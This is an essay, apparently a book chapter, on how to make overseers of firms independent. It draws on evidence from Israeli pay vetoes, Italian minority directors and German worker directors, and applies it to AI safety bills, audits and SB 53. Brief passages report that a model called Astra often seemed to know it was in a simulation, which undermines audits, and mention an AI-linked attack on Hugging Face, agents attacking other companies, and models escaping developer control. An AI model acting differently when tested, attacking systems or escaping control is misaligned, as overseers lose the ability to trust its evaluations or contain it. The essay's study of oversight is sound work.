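Most of the world's listed companies have a controlling shareholder, a person or family with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Controllers often work for the company too, and they gain from overpaying themselves. In Israel, executives from the controlling side owned 23% of the shares on average. Ignoring tax, every extra 100 shekels of pay cost an executive with that stake 23 shekels as a shareholder and cost the other shareholders 77.

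In 2011 Israel gave minority shareholders, meaning those other than the controller, a real veto over the pay of controllers and their relatives. Previously, this pay needed the support of only a third of the minority, and one approval lasted indefinitely. The reform required a majority of the minority and a new vote every three years. *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) followed 554 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange from 2008 to 2015. It compared controllers and their relatives with other executives, whose pay the veto did not cover, and tracked how each person's pay changed over time.

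Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. The gap was about 20% at companies whose first deadline fell in 2011, when executives had the least time to prepare. Roughly 36% of the new votes came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other approvals. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, had to halve his bonus to win approval. Others gave up their pay or left. The share of controllers and relatives who dropped off their company's list of best-paid executives each year rose from 6% before the reform to between 9% and 12% afterwards.

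The median controller's pay stayed at about a million shekels throughout, so the estimate depends on the comparison with other executives. The estimate also shrinks when Fried and colleagues look only at each company's two best-paid people. But the departures are hard to explain without the reform. They rose after a deadline passed, and executives who had won their vote were no more likely to drop off the list than before the reform.

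Israel changed the default as well as the required majority. Under the old rule, a controller who expected to lose could skip the vote and keep his existing pay. Under the new rule, pay above a low statutory amount stopped at a deadline unless the minority had approved it again. The study cannot separate the effect of the larger majority from that of the deadline, and the veto might have had much less effect without the deadline.

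The reform seems to have done companies little harm, but it did not make them detectably more valuable. It is less clear that minority shareholders used their veto well. Pay cuts of all kinds were more common at less profitable companies, but the minority's vote did not raise the chance of a cut more at those companies than at others. It also did not raise the chance more for executives whose pay was high for their company's size, industry and profits. Fried and colleagues infer that shareholders relied on other information, but shareholders may also have been cutting pay indiscriminately.

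A veto over pay alone would have let controllers replace lost pay with other deals, such as selling the company something at a high price. The reform also covered most of those deals, and among 108 large companies their value relative to assets roughly halved.

Controllers can also get the law changed. Delaware's courts had come to distrust independent directors who owed their seats to a controller. From 2014, judges deferred to the terms of a controller's buyout of the other shareholders only if independent directors and a majority of those shareholders had both approved them. Later rulings extended this rule to controllers' pay and loans. In 2025 the state legislature made approval by independent directors enough for all controller transactions except buyouts. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, call the change untenable, because a director whom the controller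 can replace has as much reason to please him over a loan as over a buyout. They think controlled companies played a significant role in the pressure for the change.

Shareholders can be identified and their votes counted, but the people whom an unsafe aircraft or AI model might harm can't all be gathered to vote, so someone has to hold a veto for them. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit come closest to holding such a veto at an AI company, but their careers depend on voters rather than on the outcome of any one release.

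### Let outsiders fill some of the seats

A weaker remedy leaves the board in charge but changes who elects some of its members. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed that companies with a controlling shareholder should have at least two directors who answer to the other shareholders. They advised Israel on similar rules, so they were defending a design they had helped to create.

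They distinguish three decisions: a director's first appointment, re-election and dismissal. In each, minority shareholders could have no say, a veto or the sole power to decide, which gives 27 possible combinations. They argue that the minority needs at least a veto over all three decisions, and they make a case for giving it sole power over re-election and dismissal. Both sides would have to approve a new director, so the controlling shareholder could keep out anyone unfit. The minority alone would then decide whether she stayed, so she would gain nothing by pleasing the controller. These directors would rule on the controller's own dealings with the company and leave business strategy to the rest of the board.

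A veto over director appointments gives shareholders less power than it appears to, because the controller knows the candidates and scattered shareholders rarely find their own. Hamdani found in earlier work that big Israeli investors did not vote on directors even when the law let them block the controller's choice. The British rule of 2014 also let a company hold a second vote at least 90 days after the minority rejected an independent director. That vote required only an ordinary majority, which the controller might have.

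Italy goes further and reserves at least one board seat for the list of candidates that comes second in the shareholder vote. Shareholders with roughly 1% to 2% of a company can put forward a list. If the controller's list wins 53% of the votes and a group of investment funds comes second with 20%, the funds still get a director. Controllers could defeat this by sponsoring a friendly second list, so Italian law disregards any list with links to the winner.

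Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016), in *Dissenting Directors*, searched Italian company filings and news reports from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors who had publicly disagreed with their boards. They found 54 cases at 26 companies in which a director voted against a decision, abstained or resigned in protest, and compared them with 73 cases in which a director left or abstained without complaint. Minority shareholders had appointed 42.5% of the dissenting directors and 5.4% of the others. Ten of the 23 votes against board decisions concerned deals between the company and its insiders, where minority shareholders have most to lose.

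The percentages represent about 23 cases and 4 cases, and a single director accounts for much of the dissent in telecommunications. The comparison group is also mostly people who were leaving, rather than directors who stayed and voted yes. Disputes usually become public only if someone wants them to, and a director elected by investment funds has a ready audience. So Italy's rule probably produces directors who object more, but one director in nine cannot win a vote alone, and Marchetti and colleagues did not measure whether boards acted differently as a result.

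Evidence on worker directors suggests caution here, although it concerns wages. In Germany, shareholders and workers elect a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. Companies limited by shares had to give workers a third of the board's seats until 1994, when Germany dropped this rule for those incorporated after 10 August, unless they grew past 500 employees. Older companies still had to follow it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date, and checked the result against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

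*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that worker directors had no effect on wages, and says the data rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors did not invest less, contrary to some economists' predictions, and may have invested slightly more. Finland gave workers at larger companies a say in 1991, which led to small gains in wages and bigger gains in productivity. France introduced worker directors at large companies in 2015, with similarly modest results.

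Part of the explanation is that shareholders can always outvote the workers. Many European firms also consulted their staff informally before any law required it, so the formal seats may have added little. None of these studies looked at whether worker directors stopped dangerous products, and they might not, since workers' jobs and pay often depend on the product selling. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their strong collective voice to bring back the chief executive.

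Outsiders can influence appointments without holding seats. Guo and Masulis found that boards became more willing to dismiss failing chief executives after stock exchanges required nominating committees to be independent. This is better evidence on seats than anything from Italy, because the study measured a decision that boards had to make.

### Fixed terms and protection from removal

A director with a guaranteed term has less to lose by objecting. In the earlier example, objecting cost a director an expected $480,000 because it put four years of fees at risk. That cost falls to zero if nobody can remove her before the term ends or reappoint her afterwards.

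A minimum term stops the controlling shareholder from dismissing a director early, while a maximum term limits how much reappointment he can offer as a reward. Bebchuk and Hamdani think maximum terms do harm if minority shareholders alone choose a director, because the hope of re-election then keeps her loyal to the shareholders she is supposed to protect.

No study here isolates the effect of fixed terms. The nearest evidence is Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna's work on China, as summarised by Marchetti and colleagues. Independent directors there were more likely to dissent if the chairman who had brought them in had left. Directors may object more freely once their patron can't punish them, but a chairman's departure may also mean that the company is in trouble and there is more to object to.

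A guaranteed term does not protect a director's prospects at other firms. Cassandra Marshall studied American directors who resigned in open disagreement and found that they lost 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Some probably wanted to retire, and resigning is a more drastic step than voting no. But if a director has other seats worth $2 million, as in the earlier example, losing 85% of that would cost her $1.7 million, far more than a guaranteed term would save her. The Chinese evidence conflicts. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained seats, while Ma and Khanna found that they often left the market for directors altogether.

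Firms can also push out a protected director. At the fruit company Dole, the controlling shareholder and one of his executives forced out a director who had opposed the shareholder's offer to buy shares. A rule that sounds like good governance can also be aimed at one person. Magnum removed the chair of the Ben & Jerry's board with a term limit that counted years already served. A term limit should therefore apply only to people who join after it takes effect.

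Protecting overseers from dismissal makes lazy or foolish ones as hard to remove as good ones. This is a reason to let someone other than the firm, such as a court or the attorney general, dismiss an overseer for neglect.

### Pay that does not depend on the firm

Flat cash pay produced the least biased judgments in the student experiment on audit committees. It is cheap to adopt, but its main drawback is that a member who gets the same money whatever happens has little financial reason to investigate.

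The size of the fee seems to matter less than what it depends on. The Italian directors who dissented earned an average of €113,000, against €45,000 for those who left quietly. If high fees bought silence, the directors who left quietly should have earned more. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that better-paid directors have more authority and better alternatives, though large companies may simply pay more and get more press coverage when a director objects.

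CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports on a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the review's result.

That condition would not have helped in Gujarat, where auditors risked losing a client rather than a bonus. A bill that offered the protection of Gujarat's new system would have the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. This would also have a drawback, since a developer may know better than an official which evaluators understand its models.

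Future employment is harder to police. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it now, but banning evaluators from taking such jobs for a few years would shrink an already small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, illustrates how small the field is. One member of its writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

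### Staff and direct access to information

Overseers who depend on managers for information can miss important problems even if they are honest and secure in their positions. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a remedy that banks and other large companies already use. In the standard scheme, the people who build and run a product are the first line of defence, risk specialists are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The auditors check whether the first two lines work, and they report to the board.

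Jonas Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. Capture is easy if the chief executive sets the audit team's budget and decides its promotions, so the committee that receives the reports should control both. Boeing's control over its representatives' careers undermined them even though they had expertise and access.

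*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the practical choices. Auditors who see only summaries can give little assurance, but every extra person with access to a model's inner workings is a security risk. An outside firm is more independent than employees but harder to trust with secrets. Timing also matters. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests within days of the server crash in July, and a yearly audit would have come long after the attack on Hugging Face.

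Ethics boards raise the same question of resources. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It discusses how the options under each affect risk but has no data on which work. Whether decisions bind gets the most attention, but a board that can stop a launch and has no staff of its own will mostly stop the launches that managers tell it to worry about.

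The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI developers, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It follows an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

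Such an evaluator would see things as early as an insider does, and the company could neither pay nor dismiss her. This answers much of the case for overseers who are close to the firm. But she would spend every day among the people she was checking, and might want to work for them. Her superiors could also overrule her, as senior managers at the FAA overruled their own specialists on the 787. The government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay far more. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

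### No release without written approval

A veto can only preserve the default, so an overseer is strongest when nothing can go ahead without her signature. This requirement is a small burden on the firm if she decides quickly, but a heavy one if she is slow, because safe products have to wait along with dangerous ones. An overloaded office may also start signing everything.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply this rule to the most advanced AI models, which could not be released without government approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

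Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

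An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft would let the government block dangerous deployments. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, replies that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, because other agencies would lose the power to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The disagreement is partly about which errors to expect. If officials would often block harmless models, a high threshold and review by a judge prevent a lot of waste. But if the worst harms are hard to prove in advance, a judge who must find an imminent risk will usually be too late.

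Firms can avoid an approval rule by disputing what needs approval. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. A legislature worried about delay might also set a deadline after which silence counts as consent, which would again let the firm proceed by default.

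Requiring approvals in writing helps a little. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who cleared GPT-6 Astra. If the model later did harm, a signed approval with reasons would give investigators a name and an argument to test, and the signer would know this in advance.

### Publishing refusals and overrides

Reputation can restrain a director only if people learn what she did. In the experiment with working directors, expecting the minutes to be published made those who owned shares stricter.

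Most countries let companies keep board votes private. Marchetti and colleagues explain that an Italian company can usually announce that "the board has approved" a decision without saying who opposed it. There are good reasons for this, since directors speak more freely in private and the discussion may contain business secrets. Investors can also react badly to public dissent. Italian share prices fell by an average of about 0.7% around a public vote against, and by 1% when the dissenter was appointed by minority shareholders, though these averages come from only 19 cases.

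Italian law gives directors a good reason to put objections on the record. When a board's decision harms the company, a director escapes liability if she was not negligent, had her dissent promptly written in the minutes and told the head of the company's statutory auditors. Resigning alone doesn't protect her. The rule costs almost nothing and works even if the minutes stay private.

A firm that must publish its overseer's refusals will try to avoid them. Managers can sound out members beforehand and withdraw a proposal that would lose. The withdrawal may be a success for the overseer, but it leaves nothing to publish. A departing director can cite personal reasons, which are almost impossible to check. Overrides are harder to hide because the overseer has already put her refusal in writing. A rule could require the firm to publish any decision it takes against its overseer's advice, within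 a few months and with security details removed. This would keep ordinary discussion private and make the firm explain the cases that matter most.

### Re-checks by outsiders

In Gujarat, the threat of a re-check alone seems to have made auditors more accurate. AI developers are now moving towards outside checks, but voluntarily. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire their external auditors.

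A developer that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, narrow the questions or let the contract lapse. So the accord adds an outside reviewer without most of the conditions that made reviewers honest in Gujarat. Random re-checks by a second team that the government chooses would supply some of those conditions. The re-checks would have to cover the version customers use, because a developer could change a model after the audit.

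Re-checking a model is also harder than re-checking a chimney. The UK's testers found that Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so two teams could reach the same wrong conclusion. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Auditing the company's decisions, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and who saw the results, avoids part of the problem.

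### Turning promises into legal duties

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, slightly limits this freedom. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies still design their own safeguards, but officials can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* describes this approach as flexible but in need of stronger public capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

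The fine is small compared with the cost of waiting. If holding back a model for a month cost Anthropic $570 million, as in the earlier example, a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine, even if it was certain to be caught. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on makers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of the full fine were above about 28%.

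SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment before breaking it. This is still better than letting companies change their frameworks silently, because overseers and critics get a dated explanation they can challenge. A stronger rule would make developers wait some months before weakening a framework, much as OpenAI's agreements require it to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before certain changes.

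The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more for oversight bodies than its fines. It bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to their superiors. The largest developers must also run an anonymous channel whose reports reach the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. A committee can then learn of a problem that managers left out of its papers. But the protection covers only some employees, and quarterly reports could be too slow when agents can spend a weekend attacking another company. Employees may also still be afraid to speak up, as people at Boeing were even though they knew how to report pressure.

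Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assign responsibility for risk within the company, protect staff who raise concerns and use independent outside evaluators. They may skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is a tempting excuse because the field is small. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that internal audit would help companies meet the code's demands.

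Two American bills would add heavier sanctions. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Liability covers harms that rule-writers did not foresee, but it works poorly against a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

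New federal law could also weaken existing checks. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties in the same areas. One sponsor's revised outline from November would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal law.

### How well each change has been tested

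In the table, "experiment" means researchers assigned the change at random. "Rule change" means they compared firms or people affected by a new law or listing rule with others that were not. "Correlation" means only that the change and the outcome went together. Most of the proposals specific to AI companies have not been tested in any of these ways.

| Change | Kind of test | Result | A way round it |
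|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider assigns and pays the reviewer, with random re-checks | Experiment | False pollution reports fell by about 80%; nobody knows which part did the work | Let the fee fall below the cost of honest work |
| Pay that does not depend on the decision | Experiment, with students | Least biased judgments | Offer work later |
| Publishing the discussion | Experiment, with an imaginary case | Directors with shares became stricter; others did not | Settle the matter before the meeting |
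| Veto for the people who lose, with approvals that expire | Rule change | Israeli controllers' pay 13% to 17% lower | Change the law |
| Chief executive kept out of nominations | Rule change | Boards readier to dismiss for poor results | Use friends on the committee |
| Worker directors | Rule change | No detectable effect on German wages | Outvote them |
| Directors whom minority shareholders elect | Correlation | 42.5% of Italian dissenters, against 5.4% of the comparison group | Sponsor a friendly second list |
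| Fixed terms and protection from removal | Not at all | – | Press the member to resign |
| Own staff, internal audit and direct access | Not at all | – | Control the auditors' budget and careers |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Not at all | – | Hire them, or appeal to their superiors |
| No release without written approval | Not at all on its own; the Israeli reform had a similar default | – | Cause the harm before release |
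| Fines for breaking published commitments | Not at all | – | Rewrite the commitment first |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | Not at all | – | Punish people in ways that are hard to prove |
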